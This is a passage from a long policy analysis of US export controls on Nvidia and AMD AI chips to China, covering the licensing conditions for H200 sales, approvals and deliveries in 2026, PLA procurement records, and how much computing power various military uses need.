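The MI325X reads its memory at 6,000 gigabytes a second and the H200 at 4,800. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second, is well above both limits. A chip still needs a licence if its TPP reaches the old limit of 4,800, and the new TPP ceiling is more than four times that. The memory limit made sense because the H20 had shown how useful a chip with low processing power but fast memory could be.

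A manufacturer could easily design a chip to fit under the new ceiling. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. The rule prevents this by requiring that the chip was already on sale in the United States. It also caps exports of each model to China and Macau at half the computing power that the manufacturer has sold to American users in that model since its launch. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, but it could buy none of a model that had no American sales. Because the cap applies to each model separately and rises with American sales, the rule sets no fixed limit on China's total purchases.

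Several of the other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. A separate list of military conditions requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or purposes, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and name any users located or headquartered in China or seven other places who will rent the chips remotely.

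BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It did not explain why the military uses it had listed in 2022 no longer justified a presumption of denial.

### Certifying that no chip serves the military

The laboratory tests chips before they leave the United States, so its certificate doesn't show who uses them afterwards. The exporter relies mainly on the Chinese buyer for that information. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but a visit to a data centre in China needs the Chinese government's cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* reports that the agency was short of staff even for reviewing applications.

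An inspector who got in could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the invoice, which would reveal a large diversion, but he couldn't see what the chips compute, because training a shopping assistant and training a system to recognise warships involve the same multiplications. Training a small target-recognition model of the kind found in Russian drones would take one H200 about eight hours at a tenth of its top speed. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the chip-hours available each day in a data centre with 75,000 H200s.

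The law defines a "military end user" as a military, police or intelligence service, or an organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses. An internet company with a billion customers and a few defence contracts does not obviously qualify. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so such a company might not be free to refuse a request for help or to tell Nvidia about it.

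BIS also tried to restrict models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of those models to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model it trained on licensed H200s. But nobody can tell from a published model which chips trained it, and once the model is public, the PLA can download it.

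The certificate still has some value, because a false statement to BIS is an offence and a buyer that breaks its promises risks its future supply. The list of remote users gives investigators names to check later. These conditions are much better at deterring a company from handing over 10,000 chips than at preventing it from running a small computing job for the navy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleged, in its November 2026 release of licensing data, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its Chinese sales. If so, even the list of buyers was unreliable.

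### 879,868 approvals and few deliveries

According to the committee's data, companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China since December 2025, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, by 11 May 2026. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. They would also add almost a third to the compute that ChinaTalk counted as available to China at the end of 2025.

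Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of supporting China's military. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The table draws on Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Joined the Pentagon's list |
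|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three companies in February 2026 but then withdrew that version, so the Commerce Department had reason to know they were under suspicion. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that McGuire, a former official, called the share that went to listed companies "astonishing" and doubted that the department had done a serious security review. Tencent's listing does not show that it would have used these chips for the PLA, however. The Pentagon uses the list mainly to decide which companies it will not do business with, and a company can be on it because of ties to the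 state or to military-civil fusion.

*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Vishal Mathur, 2026) lists approved sales of 75,000 chips each from Nvidia to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and from AMD to the ride-hailing company DiDi. AMD's approved sales to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent are similar in size. BIS therefore probably capped how many chips each buyer could get from each manufacturer. The documents mark these orders as approved but not shipped.

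This fits what officials said at the time. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and in April Lutnick testified that none had gone to China. By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that they had received none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House that there had been "very few shipments".

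Deliveries grew after that. Barkha Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this sum covers all licensed products of the H200's generation. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or 30,000 chips at most. Nvidia therefore sold China perhaps 100,000 chips under the new policy, though it had permission to sell several hundred thousand.

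A Reuters report from November 2026 is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At the same price, these would be worth $18 billion, over five times Nvidia's recorded sales. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already been exported. The sources may have exaggerated the number, or Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, perhaps because the buyers would pay only once the chips reached the mainland. Another source told Reuters that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which agrees well with the sales figures.

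### Beijing's own restrictions

The chips were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let most of them in. It had first objected to the H20. At the end of July 2025, two weeks after the US government agreed to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors", hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip, switch it off or read its data. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The Chinese government then told companies to stop buying H20s, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that the fate of about 700,000 promised chips was uncertain. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had also banned foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding.

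Nobody has published evidence of a back door in an Nvidia chip. But the fear of one had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, chairman Brian Mast said exporters of advanced chips needed confidence that the chips would not reach the Chinese military. Location checks would make large diversions easier to spot, but they would also give Beijing a better reason to keep the chips out.

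Beijing was probably more concerned with supporting its domestic chip industry than with security. Chinese officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 altogether, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. If Beijing seriously expected the chips to leak secrets, it probably wouldn't let its best AI companies train models on them. The split between training and inference makes more sense as industrial policy, since Chinese chips do better at inference than at training.

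The United States agreed to sell Chinese companies several hundred thousand H200s, but they received few of them, and Beijing seems to have caused most of the shortfall. 2026 is therefore a poor test of American controls at the first link in the chain.

### The security case for selling

Trump defended the H200 decision by saying it would cut demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had earlier said of the H20 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

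The argument for selling is that most AI developers won't switch to Huawei while they can buy Nvidia's chips, because they would have to rewrite and retest programs written for Nvidia's software. Huawei would lose revenue and the customers who would find faults in its products. The United States would keep its influence as a supplier, since it could later threaten to cut China off. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that officials also said the chips were generations behind the newest ones, so the United States would keep its lead.

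The approved chips had roughly as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Huawei would therefore have had to sell nothing that year for the H200 sales to leave China with no more computing power. Defenders of the sales can answer that the benefit comes later, because Huawei would make worse chips in 2030 if it had fewer customers in 2026. That is possible but uncertain, whereas China would certainly gain computing power now.

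Displacement also requires Chinese buyers to have enough chips already, because imports mostly add to the total when every available chip is being sold. The evidence suggests that buyers did not have enough. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That figure comes from one person in the Reuters report, but it fits the signs that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand.

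Some in the White House seem to have believed that Huawei had already caught up, in which case selling the H200 would have conceded little. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes a press report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that they expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The comparison is fair for whole systems, but Huawei's needs 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, and China is short of chips. The officials' production estimate was probably several times too high, since Epoch AI later expected only 430,000 910Cs in 2026.

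The argument that Nvidia needed Chinese revenue to fund its research looked stronger in early 2025, when China provided 12.5 percent of its sales. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent, yet Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year. Nvidia evidently did not need the Chinese revenue, at least while demand elsewhere exceeded what it could make. Losing sales to China would matter more if AI spending slumped.

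In early 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a different security argument, that cutting China off from chips made in Taiwan leaves it with less to lose if a war there destroys TSMC's factories. This is a serious point about the controls as a whole, but a few hundred thousand H200s, which the United States could stop selling at any time, would probably do little to make China more dependent on Taiwan.

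Opponents argued that selling the chips would help China's military. At a House hearing in January 2026, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but agreed that more American chips could greatly help its AI and its armed forces. In July, *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argued that even small sales would help both by making up for the lower quality of Chinese chips. This is plausible for AI companies, because the H200 was better than anything they could buy at home, but the military benefit is still a prediction. No public evidence links a licensed H200 to a Chinese weapon or command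 system, though there could hardly be any yet, since deliveries began only around the middle of 2026. The PLA could also have bought the few hundred chips it might need from smugglers, regardless of what BIS decided about Tencent.

Beijing's behaviour supports one part of the case for selling. Chinese officials worried that imports would slow their own chip industry, so they apparently agreed with Trump that Nvidia would take some sales from Huawei. But they could limit those imports, and making China dependent on American chips would only work if Chinese customers kept buying them out of habit. Washington had shown those customers in April 2025 that it could stop their supply overnight. Beijing then let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and kept much of the inference market for Huawei.

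## What procurement records show about the Chinese military, 2023 to 2026

PLA units post tenders online so that companies outside the traditional defence industry can bid. Some of these tenders name Nvidia chips or ask for software built on DeepSeek's models. The tenders are the best public evidence on whether weaker AI leads to a weaker military, and on how the PLA gets restricted chips for its own use.

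Most of this evidence covers only the early steps toward a working system. A military unit announces what it needs, companies bid, and the unit publishes the winner. The unit can also cancel the tender or receive no acceptable bid. After an award, the supplier still has to find and deliver the chips, and engineers have to make the system work, usually without publishing anything.

### What the researchers collected

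*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the largest collection of these records, more than 9,000 AI-related tenders, or requests for bids, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at CSET, used keywords and a language model to find the tenders, then read a large subset themselves. They found requests for software to recognise ships and submarines, predict the orbits of satellites, make deepfakes in at least ten languages and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

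The collection has no classified documents and no tenders for major weapons. The researchers defined AI broadly enough to include virtual-reality equipment and data storage, and left most tenders for chips and drones to later studies. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, so the researchers think the PLA was largely experimenting. They don't know which projects worked or whether any unit adopted the results. The findings are hard to check because the tenders are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

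CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts are a small and probably unrepresentative part of what it buys. Some award notices from early 2023 are missing, and the collected tenders and awards do not necessarily match, so dividing awards by tenders would not give a success rate.

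The award notices are most useful for showing who supplies the PLA. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of these were not under US sanctions. This supports BIS's argument that a list of known military organisations can't keep chips from the PLA.

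Neither collection focuses on chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of tenders. It reports hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026 but describes only a few of them. McFaul and Bresnick say their data can't show how much American hardware the PLA uses.

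For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the business-intelligence firm WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found that more than 540 name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may date from before the ban. The H100 figure is better evidence of demand for banned chips, because that chip needed a licence almost from the start.

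WireScreen's title says that the PLA has been "acquiring" these chips, but a record that names a chip may be only a request. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same records as attempts to buy. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* reports that John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That may well be true of some purchases, but it doesn't follow for all 540 records, and Thubron notes that the findings don't prove every attempt succeeded.

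C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, studied procurement by Chinese universities and research institutes. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that they procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Most of the military connections in its examples are indirect. For instance, Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS included this case partly because the university had supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to China's state shipbuilder. The report shows that restricted chips were fairly easy to find in China, but it provides much less evidence about military use.

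The clearest purchases are more recent. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. It had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Nvidia chips. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the university bought two more H200s in September for its cybersecurity school. The October chips were for its management school, which probably doesn't design missiles, but the notice doesn't bar other departments from using them.

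The table shows how far the public record goes in each of the main cases.

| Buyer | What it wanted | Date | Latest stage on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory | 16 H100s | May 2025 | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA buyer | DeepSeek-based command system for unmanned vehicles | Not given | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA buyer | Server with H20s | July 2025 | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
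| Cyberspace Force unit | A100-class servers for password cracking | January 2024 | Request, outcome unclear | WireScreen |
| Joint Logistics Support Force | Rented time on AI chips | Not given | Award | WireScreen |
| NUDT | 474-node cluster, chips not named | Not given | Award | WireScreen |
| State communications institute | Four A100s | July 2025 to January 2026 | Award | C4ADS |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Four H200s | September and October 2026 | Purchase | Reuters, AFP |

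None of these records confirms that a PLA unit received and used a restricted chip. Some very probably did, given how many units sought restricted chips and how many of these chips smugglers brought into China. Gregory Allen, who once worked on military AI at the Pentagon, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that advanced Nvidia chips had reached Chinese military AI research organisations.

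### Sixteen H100s for a radar laboratory

The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Such research predicts how an object will appear on radar or a heat sensor, which helps engineers hide their own aircraft and recognise the enemy's. The laboratory planned to use the language models DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Language models don't normally calculate radar reflections, so the laboratory may have wanted them for writing simulation programs or searching technical documents.

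Sixteen chips are far more than it takes to run these models. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining the model on the laboratory's own data takes much more memory, because the computer also has to store the corrections to each parameter and a running record of earlier ones. With a common method this comes to about 16 bytes per parameter:

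70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so they are about the smallest set that could retrain the whole of the larger model in this way. Suppose the laboratory had a billion tokens of text, which would be a lot for one laboratory. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, retraining would take

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

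or about 18 hours at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. Sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at the 60 percent of an H100 that DeepSeek measured, would need about 31 hours. If the software worked, then, losing the H100s would cost the laboratory half a day for each attempt. The software might not work, and weeks of engineering could be a more serious loss. But a laboratory can also train a small part of the model instead of all of it, which takes far fewer chips.

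### Password-cracking servers

In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for servers with A100-class chips and required them to run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. Computers usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. Hashcat guesses a password, calculates its hash and compares it with the stolen hash. It can test billions of guesses a second because each guess is independent of the others.

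An eight-character password made from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard has 95^8, or about 6.6 million billion, possibilities. At 100 billion guesses a second, which is realistic only for old and simple hashes, trying them all takes about 18 hours. A ninth character would raise this to 73 days. Modern systems use deliberately slow hashes, so each guess takes much longer.

Password cracking is not AI. The circuits that make an A100 good at AI don't help it calculate hashes, and a good gaming card can crack passwords at least as fast. The Stanford study of 1995 had already found that code-breaking was a poor reason to control computers. The request shows that a military cyber unit sought restricted chips, but password cracking is a poor example of a capability that depends on them.

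### The 474-node cluster

In the largest contract WireScreen found, NUDT, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the distributor Digital China 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers. That is an average of about 835,000 yuan per server, including the network and storage. In the autumn of 2025, Chinese buyers were paying around 2 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, so NUDT probably didn't get eight of Nvidia's best chips in every server. It may have bought older chips, or many servers with only ordinary processors.

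If every node had eight H100s, the cluster would contain 3,792 of them, or 0.14 percent of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counted for China at the end of 2025. It would still be big enough for serious AI research, since it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about a month.

The Chinese military can rent AI chips instead of buying them. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies and medical care for the whole PLA, awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) for time on AI chips to Paratera, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. At $2 an hour, this would buy 1.4 million chip-hours, or the use of 160 chips for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China, where they can serve a hospital and a military planner on the same day. A seller who shipped chips to the data centre might never learn that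 the military used them.

Another PLA unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have V100s or A100s available. Core-hours normally measure time on ordinary processor cores. A server might have 64 of these, so the request amounts to about 18 servers running for a year, plus access to AI chips.

### Failed tenders and disguised servers

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the PLA's access to the chips. The signs include failed tenders, supplier shortages, and purchases through shell companies. One supplier switched from trading food to distributing AI chips in one day. Some companies had one employee and existed only to bid for one blacklisted buyer.

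Delays and higher costs don't by themselves show that the PLA lost a capability. A researcher would have to find a unit that dropped or delayed a project because it could not get the chips it wanted and could not use Chinese or rented chips instead. Failed tenders are not enough evidence of this. Chinese law normally requires a buyer to start again if fewer than three companies bid, so a tender can fail even when a supplier has the chips. To judge whether the controls caused the failures, a researcher would want to know whether failures became more common after October 2022 and whether tenders for unrestricted computers failed less often.

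PLA units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, so that the transaction looked like the purchase of a Chinese computer. This could help a supplier avoid American attention. But many military tenders require Chinese technology, so some PLA units may have disguised their purchases to satisfy their superiors, evading Chinese rules rather than American ones.

Northwestern Polytechnical paid about 437,000 yuan (around $60,000) for each of its H200s in October 2026, perhaps twice what an American buyer would pay. At that premium, a company that needs 50,000 chips would pay an extra $1.5 billion, while the laboratory that wanted sixteen would pay less than $500,000 extra. China's military could easily afford that for research that mattered.

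The quantities are also small, so the controls probably could not deprive the PLA of chips. Thubron, citing a Bloomberg review of defence-linked universities, reports that many records point to a single eight-chip server or to rented computing power. If each of WireScreen's 540 records led to one such server full of H100s, and NUDT's cluster had 3,792 more, the total would be about 8,100 chips, or 0.3 percent of ChinaTalk's national count. This is a high estimate, because many records name weaker chips and some led to no purchase.

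The PLA's secret purchases could be much larger than its public ones. But even if its real demand were ten times the documented amount, it would take only 3 percent of China's compute. Demand would have to be about a hundred times the documented amount before a shortage on the scale of recent years forced hard choices between supplying the military and supplying the leading AI companies.

### Nvidia's denial

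Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them to build its military. He reasons that no army would depend on a supplier that an enemy government controls. Nvidia also disputes that the documented purchases matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

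If Huang means that the PLA doesn't want Nvidia's chips, the hundreds of requests for them in the tenders contradict him. His claim is more plausible if he means that the PLA avoids depending on them in war. McFaul and Bresnick found that many tenders require domestic technology. Relying on Nvidia is also much less risky for a laboratory than for a missile brigade. If the supply of H100s stops, the laboratory can keep using the ones it has, while a brigade that loses its spare parts may have missiles it can't fire. The PLA could reasonably buy Nvidia chips for research and insist on Chinese ones in the field.

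Rizzo's figure is right for the largest American training clusters, but DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and most of the uses in the tenders need far fewer. This only partly helps the case for chip controls. If a military project needs only a few dozen chips, Nvidia is wrong to call such small purchases unimportant, but Washington will find them almost impossible to prevent.

In December 2026, Huang told senators he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier, he had told House members that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China. Both statements could be true even if the PLA has the chips, because the suppliers in the procurement records are mostly Chinese middlemen.

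### Which military uses need many chips

Estimating the computing power for each use is more informative than counting tenders. The figures below are rough and assume H100-generation chips.

| Use | Main computing job | Approximate need |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising vehicles or ships in pictures | Training a small vision model | One chip for hours or days |
| Cracking passwords | Guessing, not AI | A few gaming cards or more |
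| Translating and summarising for one unit | Running a finished language model | One server |
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model | Retraining it on military data | 16 chips for about a day |
| Monitoring 100 million online posts a day | Running a 32-billion-parameter model | About 125 chips |
| Building a model close to the world's best | Training from scratch, plus experiments | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips |

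The estimate for online posts assumes 500 tokens per post, counting the instructions to the model. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter:

100 million × 500 × 2 × 32 billion = 3.2 × 10^21 operations a day

An H100 working at 30 percent of its peak speed can do about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so the work would take 125 chips. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system of this kind, which would use a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and find ways to influence people. This is one of the more demanding uses in their collection, yet the chips would fit in one small room. It is also the kind of work to which Huawei's chips are best suited.

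A single server with eight H20 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to Chinese companies until April 2025, was enough to run DeepSeek's R1, the best Chinese model of that time. R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, or 96 each.

For some of the most ambitious tenders, communications, sensors and data are probably bigger obstacles than computing power. A system that controls 80 aircraft over 200 miles needs radio links that survive jamming, and software that identifies submarines by sound needs good microphones and recordings of submarines. Probasco and colleagues found requests for computing power and storage to analyse ocean noise, temperature and salinity. Such projects can use a lot of hardware, but they also need years of measurements.

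Tom's Hardware reports that the buyers in WireScreen's records included units that simulate nuclear explosions, which can take a large supercomputer. Nuclear weapon design, like the earlier supercomputer cases, has little to do with whether China's language models are ahead or behind. The supercomputing centre in Jinan, which is on the Entity List, was still getting Nvidia products in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

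Only the last use in the table needs so many chips that a national shortage is likely to prevent it. None of the cases above, except perhaps NUDT's cluster, looks like an attempt by the PLA at that use. The PLA appears to leave it to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The models the PLA takes from companies

McFaul and Bresnick's main argument for the controls is that a chip shortage that slows China's private companies will also slow the PLA, because those companies, not the government, build the country's most capable models and the PLA adopts them. If they are right, the shortage will slow the PLA even though it can easily get a few hundred chips of its own.

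Procurement records are good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek and similar models. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with such models and offer "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, summarise documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other tenders asked for DeepSeek models to help with propaganda and to command a group of unmanned vehicles. To command the vehicles, the language model would presumably turn a commander's order into tasks for each one, and simpler programs would steer them.

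The tenders show only that the PLA asked for such models, though McFaul and Bresnick say it "is deploying" them. Still, it would be surprising if nobody in the PLA were using an open-weight model, since a unit can download one for free and needs little more than a server and an engineer to run it.

The argument then requires that the controls made Chinese models worse or later, and that this affected the PLA. By the rough calculation in the discussion of DeepSeek, the controls may have delayed Chinese developers by between two weeks and nine months. The Anhui unit published its tender within about two months of R1's release, and many AI tenders set deadlines of three to six months, so a model released half a year late could reach a military unit half a year late. Such an effect is more plausible for AI models than for most weapons because the PLA adopts software much faster than new missiles.

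But PLA buyers don't always ask for the best model. When the radar laboratory published its request in May 2025, R1 had been free to download for four months, yet the laboratory chose two models with a tenth or less of R1's parameters. One of these, DeepSeek-70B, was probably a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers. If so, most of the computing used to make it took place in Meta's data centres, and no restriction on exports to China could have prevented that. American companies have continued to publish open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the PLA can use models at least as capable as these whatever happens to Chinese developers.

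A delay also matters more for some tasks than for others. A translation model from early 2026 may be hardly more useful to an intelligence officer than one from the previous summer. A model used to plan operations or look for weaknesses in foreign networks might be much more useful if it is six months more advanced, particularly if the other side already has one. To run thousands of such models at once, a military would also need roughly as many chips as a large company uses.

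In CSET's own work, Probasco and colleagues caution that the American lead in the best models does not mean the US military will use AI better than the PLA, because deployment is a separate problem. By the same reasoning, a lag of several months at the frontier need not put China at a serious disadvantage.

The civilian-model argument is still the best military case for restricting chips to all of China. It explains how the controls could affect the PLA even though they can't keep chips out of its laboratories. But the public evidence supports only a possible delay of some months in some kinds of software, and nobody has shown that a Chinese military unit performs worse because of it.

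### Data, testing and officers

The Chinese defence writers Bresnick studied spent much more time on other obstacles. They wrote before DeepSeek existed, but better language models don't solve most of the problems they described.

Military data is scarce, partly because the PLA lacks recent combat experience, and some of it is hard to use. Some authors doubted that anyone could reliably label data from a real battle, because the enemy tries to deceive the sensors and nobody may know afterwards what was really there. An AI system that learns from wrong labels will repeat the mistakes. Bresnick also describes complaints that the PLA keeps such poor track of its data that other units and suppliers don't know it exists. CSET's later study found many tenders for data collection, which suggests that the PLA has started to work on this.

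Testing is also difficult, because engineers can't try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Several authors wanted tests of each part as well as of the whole, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm. The PLA also lacked common standards for data, algorithms and communications. One of the articles described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions", in which different organisations build systems that can't easily work together. Buying many small prototypes on short deadlines, as the PLA did in 2023 and 2024, is a good way to find out what works, but it could lead to more incompatible systems.

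Some authors doubted AI systems that can't explain themselves, and also worried that people would rely on them too readily. The PLA's leaders doubt their officers' judgement, and according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes AI can make up for this by suggesting targets and courses of action. But someone still has to decide when the software is wrong, and officers who struggle to make good decisions without it may struggle with that too.

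Some of these obstacles are partly related to chips. Some writers wanted to make up for missing combat data with simulated battles, and a few complained about the computing power available for combining data from different sensors. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the PLA's attempts to solve these problems. More chips would help with simulation, but would do little about incompatible equipment, unlabelled sonar recordings or commanders who don't trust the results.

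## Cyber capability and rented chips, 2025 to December 2026

Cyber operations avoid most of the obstacles that slow the PLA's other AI projects. They take place on computers, so an attacker needs no new sensors or radio links, and engineers can test their tools on copies of the software they want to attack. If any part of a military can become more capable within months by using a better language model, it is probably the cyber units.

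The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave cyber operations more weight as AI models improved. It did not include them among the main military uses it listed in October 2022, but it mentioned cyber attacks in 2023 and cyber operations in 2024, when it restricted high-bandwidth memory. In November 2026 BIS justified a new rule on rented chips partly by the danger of "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption". It also cited the dangers of more effective conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

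### Long simulated attacks

Early language models could explain a flaw in a program or write a short script, but a real intrusion takes many steps in a row. Testers therefore build practice networks with deliberate weaknesses and measure how far a model gets without human help. By 2026 the best models had begun to complete long exercises on these networks.

A small gain in reliability matters a lot in such a test. If an attack has n steps, and a model gets through each one with probability p and cannot retry, it completes the attack with probability

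p^n

On a task with 30 steps, all of which must succeed, a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step succeeds about 4 percent of the time, and one that is 98 percent reliable succeeds about 55 percent of the time. Real models can often retry failed steps, so success rises less abruptly as reliability improves. Still, one model may fail almost every time and its successor a few months later may usually succeed. A lag of a few months could therefore matter more in cyber operations than in translation, where the older model is nearly as useful.

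An unmonitored practice network is easier to attack than a real one. Staff at a well-run organisation may notice an intruder and shut it out, so completing an exercise without defenders doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended target.

### Time to patch

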